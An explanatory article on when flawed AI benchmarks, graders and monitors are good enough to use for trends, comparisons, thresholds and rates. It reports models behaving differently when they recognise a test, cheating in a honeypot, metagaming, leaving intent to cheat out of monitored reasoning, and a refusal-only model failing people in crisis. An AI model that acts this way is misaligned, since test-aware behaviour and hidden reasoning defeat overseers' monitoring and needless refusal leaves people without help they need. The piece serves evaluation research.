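# When noisy AI evaluation metrics and monitors are good enough to use

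## Noisy metrics, monitors and the uses they are put to

AI developers, outside evaluators and regulators learn about AI systems mostly through indirect measurements. They run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored test tasks. They also use one language model to grade another's answers, and software that monitors a working system and flags anything that looks wrong. All of these methods produce errors. Evaluators also find it very difficult to make sure that a result holds outside the specific test setting, according to Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Developers still have to make decisions, and a method too inaccurate for one decision may be good enough for another.

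In November 2026, OpenAI published *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test checks whether an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks with tools, respects the warnings it encounters. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

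The gap seems to come from what the models thought the test was about. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly wrote in their reasoning that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they wrote that it was about resisting malicious planted instructions. An agent that mistakes a warning for a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the agent about the test. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, while telling it the correct or an incorrect purpose changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

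The test score greatly overestimated how often these models ignore warnings in real use, but it was more useful for choosing between them. Models with higher test scores tended to do better in real use, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* takes this as a sign that the test kept "useful signal for comparing models". The evidence for this is limited, because it covers only six models and the researchers could match test cases to real ones only approximately. The gap between test and real-use scores also varies by up to 27.2 points across models, so two models whose test scores differ by less than that could in principle rank in the opposite order in real use.

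### Instruments and what they measure

A metric is a rule that turns a system's behaviour into a number, such as the share of warnings that an agent respects. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, separate the metric from the criterion it quantifies, because an evaluator who confuses the two cannot ask whether the metric is good. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports an example of this problem from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A chatbot that refused every question about suicide could score well on refusal rate, the share of requests it turns down, while failing to support a person in crisis or direct them to human help.

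A monitor is a program, often an AI model, that reviews a system's activity and flags what looks harmful or improper. The monitors described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) check a model's written reasoning and actions for mistakes and unsafe behaviour, and the company monitors every internal deployment in which models use tools.

An AI grader is a language model that scores another model's outputs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes one used in Anthropic's automated audits, which scores transcripts from 1 to 10 for signs that the audited model acted differently because it was aware of being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of its transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Carro and colleagues advise against using a grader from the same model family as the system under test, since models tend to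 favour their own outputs. They also warn that the order in which a grader is shown two answers can sway its choice.

A construct is the property an evaluation is meant to measure, and a metric is the number that stands for it. For example, the count of false claims in a hundred transcripts is a metric for the construct of honesty. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) follows the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl in defining a construct as a theoretical attribute that nobody can observe directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that a benchmark therefore differs from a ruler, because it is used to measure an abstract quality for which no definite metric exists. In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues reviewed more than four hundred benchmarks and found that about half of the papers gave no clear definition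 of what they meant to measure. Anthropic's guide for grant applicants, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, requires a clearly defined construct, including what counts as a pass or a fail.

Reliability is how far repeated measurements of the same thing agree, for instance whether three AI graders give one transcript the same mark. Validity is how far the evidence supports a given interpretation or use of a score. *Validating Claims About AI*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the example of a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its score is good evidence that it can solve such problems, but much weaker evidence of expert-level mathematical reasoning, which also requires common sense and adaptability. One way to look for evidence of validity is to check whether scores on benchmarks for similar concepts rise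 and fall together across many models, while benchmarks for different concepts stay distinguishable. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) does this for 56 benchmarks. A weak correlation between benchmarks for similar concepts may mean that a benchmark is poor, or that the concept itself has loosely connected parts.

An instrument can be highly reliable but have almost no validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. Repeated runs would give about the same 38%, but that score would not be evidence that an agent can book flights. Similarly, when a panel of graders all score the same distorted material, their agreement doesn't show that their scores are valid (Caban, 2026).

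### The parts of a reading

Random error varies from one measurement to the next and averages out. Language models pick their words partly by chance, so the same agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. An artefact is a feature of a score that comes from the measurement method rather than the construct. Bean and colleagues give the example of a model that is bad at producing JSON, a strict text format for data. On benchmarks that require answers in JSON, it may look incapable of many things it can do. Artefacts can also inflate scores. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of AI assistance that raises people's scores through fluent or long-winded text without improving their skill. Drift is a change over time in a metric's or monitor's error. For example, a newer model may recognise that a test environment is artificial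 when its predecessor took it for real work.

A simple model puts these pieces together:

R(t) = T(t) + B + D(t) + E

R(t) is the reading at time t and T(t) is the true value. B is a bias that is the same at every measurement. D(t) is the part of the bias that has changed since the first measurement, so it starts at zero. E is random error with an average of zero. An artefact belongs to B if it stays the same and to D(t) if it grows or shrinks.

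Repeating a measurement reduces only the random error, E. With n independent repeats, the typical size of the random error in the average falls in proportion to 1/√n. If a system truly passes half of all tasks of some kind, a test of 100 such tasks has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and a test of 10,000 has a standard error of half a point. If the test is also biased by 20 points, using more tasks doesn't reduce that bias.

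Which errors count as random depends on what the evaluator varies between repeats. Many agent tests use a language model to play the customer, and Caban reports a study in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points with the choice of that model. If an evaluator reruns the test with the same simulated customer every time, that customer's slant affects every result and becomes part of B. Using many different simulators turns the differences among them into random error, which averages out. Averaging would not correct faults that all the simulators share, such as the tendency of simulated customers in that study to ask more questions and be more polite than real ones. Evaluators have more to vary when they test more complex systems. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a model to a full system to several interacting agents adds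 sources of variance.

A small experiment shows how much harm D(t) can do. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran two generations of a Claude model in a honeypot, a test environment that tempts a model to cheat. Some runs began with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line lowered the cheating rate from 57% to 53% for the older model, Fable 5.1, and from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2. If the runs without the line give the true values, a benchmark that includes it has a bias B of −4 points for the older model and a further bias D of −23 points for the newer one. On that assumption, cheating fell by 23 points between the generations, but the benchmark shows a fall of 46. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The runs without the line are also only a proxy for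 the true values, because the honeypot was obvious.

### Six uses

Developers and evaluators put such readings to six main uses, and the uses differ in which part of the error has to be small.

- Tracking a trend means following one quantity over time. METR, an independent research organisation, estimated that scores of Anthropic's models since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The bias may be large, but it must stay nearly constant compared with the change that one wants to see.
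- Comparing two systems means asking which has more of some property. When Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", the company explains in Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations. The instrument must err by about the same amount on both systems, or at least by amounts that differ less than the systems do.
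- A threshold decision is an action that depends on whether a value lies above or below a fixed line. A rule to pause a training run once the number of misalignment flags passed a set level would be one; OpenAI does consult such flags when it decides whether to continue, modify or pause a run. The whole error, constant bias included, must be smaller than the distance between the reading and the line.
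- Acting on a single alert means, for example, suspending an agent because a monitor flagged one transcript. Most flags must be correct, unless a false alarm costs little.
- Estimating how common something is means turning flags or scores into a rate. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* gives such a figure for metagaming, which is reasoning about the test or its scoring: a monitor flagged it, and reviewers confirmed it by hand, in about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations. One must know how often the instrument misses cases and how often it raises false alarms. Checking flags by hand deals with false alarms only, and the cases that the monitor missed stay out of the count, so a figure of this kind is more likely too low than too high.
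- Serving as a training signal means that the developer rewards a model for its score and so changes the model's behaviour. The instrument must remain accurate on the new behaviour that training brings about, including any trick that raises the score alone. Carro and colleagues cite Goodhart's law here, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

The warnings test at OpenAI, for example, had some value for comparing systems but would have given a badly wrong estimate of a rate.

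### An example monitor

A monitor that outputs only yes or no can make two kinds of error, missed cases and false alarms. For example, a hypothetical monitor checks transcripts of an AI agent's work, each of which is either bad, meaning the agent did something improper, or harmless. The monitor's sensitivity, the share of bad transcripts it flags, is 80%, so it misses one in five. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless transcripts it flags, is 2%.

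The practical meaning of these figures also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are truly bad, and on precision, which is the share of flagged cases that are truly bad. Someone who has just received an alert wants to know the precision. Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the monitor, so the same monitor can have high precision in one workplace and low in another.

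The 80% also depends on the model being monitored. OpenAI notes that a model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves this out of its reasoning. If the next model writes down less of its reasoning, sensitivity can drift downward even if nobody changes the monitor.

### Four views on when a flawed measure will do

One view is that a metric is valid only for a stated use. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) develops this view for AI, treating validity as a property of the claim someone bases on a score, so each new claim needs its own support. A more permissive view is that a flawed metric can still track a trend if its error stays steady. A third view is that a flawed metric can trigger a decision if the threshold allows for error. Engineers do this with a guard band, a safety margin between the limit that matters and the reading at which they act. Caban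 takes the strictest view, that an unvalidated score should not decide anything important. He does not call agent evaluations worthless, but he considers them less valid than their current use implies.

People can hold several of these views together, and much of the disagreement is about facts. The case for trends depends on whether a metric's error stays the same from one generation of models to the next. Even if it does, an estimate of growth may not be enough to establish that a system has crossed a threshold. The dispute over monitors is about what a single flag means when misbehaviour is rare. Caban's demand for validation would be easier to meet if a few human labels were enough to correct an automated score. People who hold any of the four views also have to consider what happens to a metric once developers train or select models on it.

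## The view that a metric is valid only for a stated use

People who hold this view think "Is this benchmark valid?" is an incomplete question, because the same score can be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another. Before judging a metric, they want to know what someone intends to conclude from it and do as a result.

### Kane's chain of inferences

The view comes from educational testing, where one exam score can determine whether a person gets into a university. AI researchers now use the version in Michael Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). For Kane, an interpretation or use of a score is valid if it is clearly stated and supported by appropriate evidence. The evaluator first writes down every inference that leads from the test taker's performance to the final conclusion or decision, then looks for evidence for and against each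 one.

Suppose a university uses an English essay to decide which foreign applicants to admit. The argument has four steps:

1. From performance to score. Examiners read the essay and give it 6 out of 9. The university can test their consistency by having two of them mark the same essays separately.
2. From this score to the average score the applicant would get with other topics and other examiners. Kane calls this generalisation, and several essays from each applicant would provide evidence for it.
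3. From that average to how well the applicant writes during a degree, which is extrapolation. The university can compare exam scores with later coursework.
4. From writing ability to a decision, such as admitting everyone who scores at least 6.

The fourth step needs a different kind of evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, take three conditions for this step from Kane: the rule must serve its goal, treat relevant groups fairly, and have no bad effects on the wider system, such as leading schools to teach only exam essays.

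Kane compares the steps to the spans of a bridge, since the conclusion can fail if a single step fails. Evaluators should therefore work on the weakest step. Adding a thousand questions to a benchmark strengthens the generalisation step, but not the extrapolation step if the new questions are all of the same kind.

Some specialists think validity shouldn't cover decisions based on a score. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and the support for using it. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider both, but as separate questions. The interpretation of a score can be sound even when a particular use of it is unjustified. The dispute is partly about terminology, because a developer who wants to release a model based on a score needs both kinds of support either way.

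### Adequacy for purpose and context of use

Philosophers of science have developed a similar view of scientific models, such as climate simulations. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, proposes that scientists test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. It makes little sense to test whether the whole model is true, because these models contain simplifications known to be false.

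She defines adequacy in two ways. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose, even if similar uses would often fail. It is adequate in a context of use if using it in that context is very likely to achieve the purpose. One of her examples is a model of storm surges, the local rises in sea level near a hurricane. The purpose is to predict whether the water at certain places will exceed a hazardous level within 48 hours, and the context is forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center following a fixed procedure in ordinary conditions. Developers who rely on a metric repeatedly need it to be adequate in their context of use, and one correct verdict is weak evidence that it is.

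Parker adds that an evaluator has to check who will use a model, how, and in what circumstances. A model can be accurate and still fail to explain anything if its equations are too complex for its users to follow. An inaccurate model can still be adequate if its errors cancel out or if users correct them afterwards, as weather forecasters do with known biases. By the same reasoning, a monitor with many false alarms may be adequate for a team that reviews every flag, but inadequate for software that suspends an agent at the first flag.

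Climate scientists have applied this standard to CMIP6, a set of climate models from many research groups. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) reports that they gave some of the models less weight or excluded them when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. In *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, Bokulich and Parker (2021) extend the standard from models to data, which would include benchmark scores.

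Drug regulators also use the phrase "context of use". The US Food and Drug Administration qualifies a biomarker, a measurable sign of a biological process or disease, for a stated use in drug development. For example, a blood test might qualify for choosing trial patients because it predicts who will get worse. A company that wanted to use the same test to prove that its drug works would have to make a separate case, because a drug might improve the test result without improving the patient's health. The regulators' practice adds an outside body that decides which use the evidence covers and records it in writing.

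### How the view entered AI evaluation

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this way of thinking to AI in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They argued that many harms people describe as unfairness arise when a system measures something other than what its designers meant to measure. One of their examples is a health programme that used the cost of patients' care as a measure of their need for it. Patients who had received less treatment for the same illness therefore looked healthier than they were.

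Later researchers applied the idea to benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* describes a four-level scheme from 2025 that separates a broad background concept, a precise version of that concept, the measurement instrument and the resulting measurements. Under this scheme, a developer must make the concept precise before validating the instrument. Another proposal is to publish models' results on each question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that benchmark documentation gives too little of this question-level evidence to support the intended interpretation of a score.

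*Measurement to Meaning* and Freiesleben and Zezulka's paper both start from the claim that someone wants to make. Freiesleben and Zezulka work out the conditions in most detail, and they summarise the logic in one line:

M ∧ A → I

The measurement M supports the inference I only together with a set of additional assumptions A, so the evaluator has to state those assumptions and find evidence for them. If the evidence is weak, the evaluator narrows the inference and checks again.

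For generalisation, M is the average error on the n test cases:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to case i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between them. The inference is about R(f), the average error the model would make on an unlimited supply of new cases from the same source. Three assumptions are sufficient to support it: the test data are independent of the model, which rules out training on them; the cases are independent draws from one distribution; and there are enough cases.

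Broader claims need more assumptions. Extrapolating from a result requires evidence that it holds on related tests and doesn't depend too much on the scoring rule. Drawing a conclusion about a general ability also requires reasons to think the test captures the essential aspects of that ability. Using the result to make a decision requires meeting Kane's conditions about goals, fairness and wider effects as well.

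Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this view to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to measure progress in image recognition. When a research team built a new test set by the original method, models performed about 11 to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Studies with other image collections found the same pattern. ImageNet scores are therefore good evidence of which models classify images better, but poor evidence of how often a model will be wrong on other images.

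Their other case shows almost the reverse. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used survey data on more than 4,200 families to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out at age 15. The challenge shows that all the models predicted school grades poorly, but it doesn't reliably show which was best, because the top-ranked model changed in more than half of the cases when researchers resampled the test data. The best model scored 0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than using the average grade for everyone. So rankings are not always more trustworthy than absolute scores.

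The low scores don't support the inference some social scientists wanted to draw, that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. The survey had nearly 13,000 variables for those 4,200 families and still missed important facts. In follow-up interviews, researchers found that one child with better grades than predicted had strong social support outside the immediate family, which the survey hadn't recorded. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept the narrower claim that predictions from the data typically available are very likely to be poor.

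Benchmark developers often don't make such arguments. *The Benchmark Trap* notes that slightly less than half of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues had no reported justification or evidence that they measured the intended construct. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites the same review's finding that only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

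Critics have found the same gap in AI companies' safety reports. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* objects that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain why their test results indicate safety. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined tests of whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. It found that readers could interpret the benchmarks, since example questions were usually available, but that the companies published too little about the other kinds of test for readers to tell what the results meant.

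### A refusal rate as a measure of safety

The refusal rate on questions about suicide, which Anthropic discussed in November 2026, shows where such an argument can fail. Suppose a developer sends a model 1,000 messages about suicide and self-harm, counts the refusals, and wants to use the count to conclude that the model is safer than another.

In the first step, scoring, an AI grader marks each answer as a refusal or not, and it can make mistakes. Anthropic cautions that a grader may rate an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even if it also contains harmful information, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The developer can compare a sample of the grades with human judgements.

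The next step is to generalise to similar messages. This fails if the model saw the test messages in training, or if they all share an unusual style. If the sample is good, 1,000 messages give a fairly precise estimate, with a standard error of about half a percentage point at a refusal rate of 97%. The developer can then say that the model declines messages of this kind when someone sends them once, without a longer conversation. This is useful, for instance, for checking whether a new safeguard works on such messages.

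Extrapolating to real conversations is harder because users can approach a harmful request gradually. In an Anthropic example reported by Business Standard, a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they suggest a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic therefore recommends simulated conversations in which the model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. A test made up of single messages can't show how a model handles such a conversation, however many messages it includes.

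Even if all these steps hold, they don't show that the model is safer, because refusing is sometimes the unsafe response. Ryan reports that Anthropic wrote, "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". This can badly distort a comparison between models. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 messages ask for a method of self-harm, and the other 800 come from people in distress who need support. Model A refuses everything. Model B refuses most of the harmful requests and few of the others, and gives good support whenever it answers a person in distress.

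| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall refusal rate | 100% | 23% |
| Harmful requests answered | 0 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
| People in distress refused | 800 of 800 | 40 of 800 |

Model A has a much higher refusal rate, but it helps none of the 800 people who need support. If the right response is to refuse the 200 harmful requests and help the other 800 people, A responds correctly to 20% of the messages and B to 95%. The refusal rate is therefore not a valid basis for comparing the two models or judging how safe either one is.

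Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. These two rates describe the models much better, but they don't determine which is safer, because A answers fewer harmful requests and B refuses fewer people in distress. Someone has to decide how much worse one error is than the other. If refusing a person in distress does 1 unit of harm and answering a harmful request does k units, A does 800 units of harm on this test and B does 40 + 10k, so B is safer if k is below 76.

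That limit also depends on how often each kind of message occurs in real use. If only 1% of real messages were requests for a method of self-harm and each model's error rates stayed the same, B would be safer for any k below about 1,880. Deciding which model to release therefore requires a value judgement and data about users, neither of which the test provides.

The claim that a model is "safer", without qualification, is broader still. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 questions from public benchmarks, which found none that covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A developer could combine many such benchmarks into a safety score that contained no evidence about these dangers. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting a model's capability, the robustness of its behaviour and its developer's disclosures separately instead of as one score. Separate results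 make it easier to see which claim each piece of evidence supports.

### Are the demands too heavy?

One objection is that validating a metric for each use takes too long when developers replace their models every few months. Freiesleben and Zezulka concede that their framework requires substantial work from researchers, and that even specifying the intended inference can be difficult.

But much of the work carries over from one model to the next. In the refusal example, the reasons for thinking that a person in crisis needs support don't depend on the model being tested. The developer can also keep using evidence that the test messages resemble real ones, until users change how they write. For each new model, the developer has to check again whether the model has seen the test messages, whether the grader handles its style of answer, and whether its answers to single messages predict its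 behaviour in conversations.

Rejecting a claim is also often quicker than establishing it. For example, showing that refusal rate alone can't establish safety takes no experiment, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect rate.

Parker answers a similar objection about climate models. It is often unclear whether these models can predict long-term changes within a stated margin of error, so she suggests asking whether they are adequate for an easier purpose, such as showing which changes are possible. Similarly, a developer who can't establish that a model is safer can report that it declines a certain kind of message. Parker also says that evaluation need not always be strict, but that more care is desirable where a wrong verdict could have serious consequences.

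These replies work well for narrow claims and everyday engineering, but less well for a release decision, where the stakes are high, the claim is broad and time is short. A narrower claim is easier to defend, but it may give the decision little support. Parker accepts that evaluators will sometimes remain very unsure whether a model is adequate for any purpose that matters to them. She considers this an unfortunate limit on what they know, not a fault in the view. A developer in that position can still release the model, but can't cite the score as the justification.

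It can also be unclear who is able to check that a metric is valid for a given use. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues from a case in microbiome research that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good standard when the people who use the data are not the people who generated it. Most researchers likewise use benchmarks that others built, and can't control how the builders chose the questions. Freiesleben and Zezulka want benchmark builders to explain their choices and stay in close contact with users. This would help with the uses that builders expect, but builders can't anticipate every later use.

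### What if there is nothing to validate against?

An objection to this view is that it requires evidence that can't exist in the most important cases. The university in the earlier example can compare exam scores with coursework, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon has no comparable record, and nobody wants to create one.

Parker illustrates this problem with a simulation of how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor. Scientists don't want to wait for an accident to test it, but they can check how well it predicts the spread of other materials in other places. These indirect tests support the simulation only weakly if the places differ in relevant ways, such as when the test sites are flat and the land around the reactor is hilly. AI evaluators can similarly use harmless substitute tasks, but they need reasons to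 think success on the substitute predicts success on the dangerous task.

Evaluators can also compare scores across tests of related and unrelated attributes, as *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* does, but this requires a theory of which attributes should be related. Freiesleben and Zezulka think such theories are hard to find for language models, because it is unclear how the models work internally and whether their "cognition" is comparable to ours. They add that these conditions are hard to meet even for people, after decades of research.

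The lack of an independent criterion therefore affects some claims much more than others. Clinicians can judge whether a model's answers to people in crisis are appropriate, so a claim about those answers can be tested fairly directly. A claim that a model is honest in general, or that it would never resist human control, has to rely on indirect tests and on theory that is still weak. An evaluator who applies this view consistently will make such claims tentatively or not at all, even when the scores are excellent.

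## The view that a flawed metric can still track a trend

A developer that can't establish how often its agents misbehave may still be able to show that they misbehave less than they did a year ago. People who defend this use of a metric accept that its readings are wrong and only need the error to be the same each time.

### Why a constant bias cancels

In the model R(t) = T(t) + B + D(t) + E, where B is the constant bias and D(t) is its drift, subtracting an earlier reading from a later one gives:

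R(t₂) − R(t₁) = [T(t₂) − T(t₁)] + [D(t₂) − D(t₁)] + [E₂ − E₁]

If the bias B stays constant, subtracting one reading from the other cancels it, no matter how large it is. The difference is the true change plus some random error, which more data will reduce. A bathroom scale that reads 3 kg too heavy still shows a 2 kg loss correctly. The same subtraction works for two models that an evaluator tests on the same day.

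The bias stays constant only if the evaluator uses the same tasks, grader and protocol each time. The protocol includes the instructions, tools, time limit and number of attempts. Any remaining artefact must also affect all the models alike. On a maths benchmark that requires answers in JSON, for example, a generation of models that has learned the format will score higher than its predecessor even if it is no better at maths.

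Sometimes an evaluator has to change the test, for example because a company withdraws the language model that served as the grader. The evaluator then needs a link study, which means running the old and new versions of the test on the same models. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 with the old grader and 54, 64 and 74 with the new one. The new grader is 6 points stricter on all three, so the evaluator can add 6 points to later scores and continue the series. If the new scores were 54, 68 and 79, the graders would differ by 6 points on the weakest model and by 1 on the strongest, so adding the same number to every new score would not make the two series comparable.

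The example monitor flags 80% of bad transcripts and 2% of harmless ones. If p is the share of transcripts that are truly bad, the share it flags is:

F = 0.80p + 0.02(1 − p) = 0.02 + 0.78p

Suppose that misbehaviour halves from one quarter to the next, and then halves again.

| Quarter | True rate of misbehaviour | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 3.56% |
| Second | 1% | 2.78% |
| Third | 0.5% | 2.39% |

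The flag rate falls whenever misbehaviour falls, so its direction is right. Its level is wrong throughout, and would still be 2% if the agents never misbehaved. It also understates the relative improvement. Misbehaviour falls by 50% between the first two quarters, but the flag rate falls by only 22%, because most flags are false alarms, which hardly change. The flag rate then falls by 14% between the second and third quarters, so a developer looking at percentages would think progress was slowing, even though misbehaviour halved both times.

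Differences in the flag rate are more trustworthy. The flag rate falls by 0.78 percentage points and then by 0.39, while the true rate falls by 1 point and then by 0.5. Each fall in the flag rate is 78% of the true one, so the developer can conclude that the true rate's second fall was half as large as its first, even without knowing the monitor's sensitivity or false positive rate. In general, if a metric equals a + kT, where T is the true value and a and k are constants, subtracting one measurement from another removes a, and dividing one difference by another removes k.

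### How much change the noise can hide

Subtracting one score from another removes the bias but increases the random error, because both scores contribute to it. The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), so a score of 70% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. If a second model gets a similar score on 200 different questions, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or about 4.6 points. Under the usual rule of two standard errors, an evaluator would need a gap of about 9 points to be confident that one model is better.

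Evaluators can do much better by giving both models the same questions and comparing them question by question. This is called a paired comparison. Suppose the old model gets 140 of 200 right and the new one gets 150. They agree on most questions: both are right on 136 and both wrong on 46. The new model alone is right on 14, and the old model alone on 4. If b and c are these last two shares, 7% and 2%, the standard error of the difference is:

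√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n) = √((0.09 − 0.0025)/200) ≈ 2.1 points

The new model's lead of 5 points is 2.4 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence that it is better on questions of this kind. If the evaluator ignored the pairing, the standard error would be 4.5 points and the same lead could easily be chance. Pairing reduces the standard error for the same reason that a constant bias cancels. Both models usually lose the point on a very hard question, or on one with a wrong answer key, so the difference between their scores doesn't change.

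A score on one run depends on which questions are in the test and on luck in how the model answers them. Running the same questions again reduces only the error from luck. For the model that scores 70%, the variance per question is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Suppose 0.12 of this comes from some questions being harder than others and 0.09 from luck on each run. With K runs of the 200 questions, the standard error is √((0.12 + 0.09/K)/200). Five runs would lower it from 3.2 points to 2.6, but even unlimited runs wouldn't bring it below 2.4. Repeats help more when the evaluator tracks changes in the score on a fixed set of questions, because the choice of questions then adds no error to the change. In that case, five runs reduce the remaining error in each score from 2.1 points to 0.9.

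A trend usually rests on more than two readings. If each reading has an independent error of σ, the standard error of the fitted slope is:

σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Here tᵢ is the time of each reading and t̄ is the average time. For six monthly readings the sum is 17.5, so an error of 4 points per reading gives a slope error of 4/√17.5, or about 1 point a month. A real improvement of 3 points a month would stand out, but one of 1 point a month would not. Twelve monthly readings would reduce the slope error to about a third of a point, because there are more of them and they cover a longer period. More readings don't help if the bias drifts steadily, since a bias that grows by 1 point a month adds 1 point a month to the slope.

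Detecting a change in the rate of a rare event takes a lot of data. When misbehaviour falls from 2% to 1%, the example monitor's flag rate falls by 0.78 points. With 1,000 transcripts in each quarter, the standard error of that difference is also 0.78 points, so the developer could easily see no fall. With 10,000 transcripts in each quarter, the standard error drops to 0.25 points and the fall is clear.

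### Noise from the way the test is run

These formulas leave out differences in how evaluators set up a test. *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a blog post, treats a score as the joint result of the model, its settings, the scoring method and the harness, which is the code that connects the model to the test. Its author guesses that small changes to each of these would rearrange the top five models on most benchmarks. Some measured effects are large, such as that of changing the simulated customer in agent tests.

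Tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026 show how such a choice can affect one model and not its rivals. Anthropic's safeguards flagged some of the test prompts. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, most evaluators used the model through Anthropic's API, where a flagged prompt produced a refusal. An evaluator could then count the task as a failure or pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The first option penalises Fable 5 for tasks it might have solved, and the second gives it credit for another model's work.

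Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave Fable 5 a score of 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions, more than 7 points ahead of the next model. In 9% of the tasks, Fable 5 refused and the test fell back to an older model. If the 53% includes the older model's answers and half of those were right, counting them as failures would lower the score by 4.5 points and remove more than half of the lead. Repeating the test with the same scoring rule wouldn't reveal this problem, and comparing Fable 5 with models that refuse fewer tasks wouldn't cancel it out.

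### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best case for tracking trends with flawed metrics is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI. A single benchmark can rarely track a long trend, because models soon get nearly everything right and the score stops rising. The index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability (Epoch AI, *Overview*). Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind funded. The method adapts item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who took different exams.

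The method assumes that one equation links every model to every benchmark:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

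Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more index points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the same rise takes about 35 points. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near that difficulty, while WeirdML covers a wider range.

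Only the scores are observable, so Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce them. Models tested on several benchmarks let Epoch put those benchmarks on a common scale. If the same models score 90% on one benchmark and 30% on another, the second is harder, and Epoch can still place a model on the common scale if it was tested only on the second. This works like a link study with many models and instruments at once.

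A plain average would be a poor substitute, because most models have scores on only some of the tests. Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible total. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated cases in which weak systems had scores only on easy tests and strong ones mainly on hard tests. With a third of the results missing and large differences in difficulty, the average-score ranking's correlation with the true ranking fell to 0.81, while the item response model's stayed above 0.99. However, Kang generated the data with an item response model, which favours that method, and real benchmark scores may not follow its equation.

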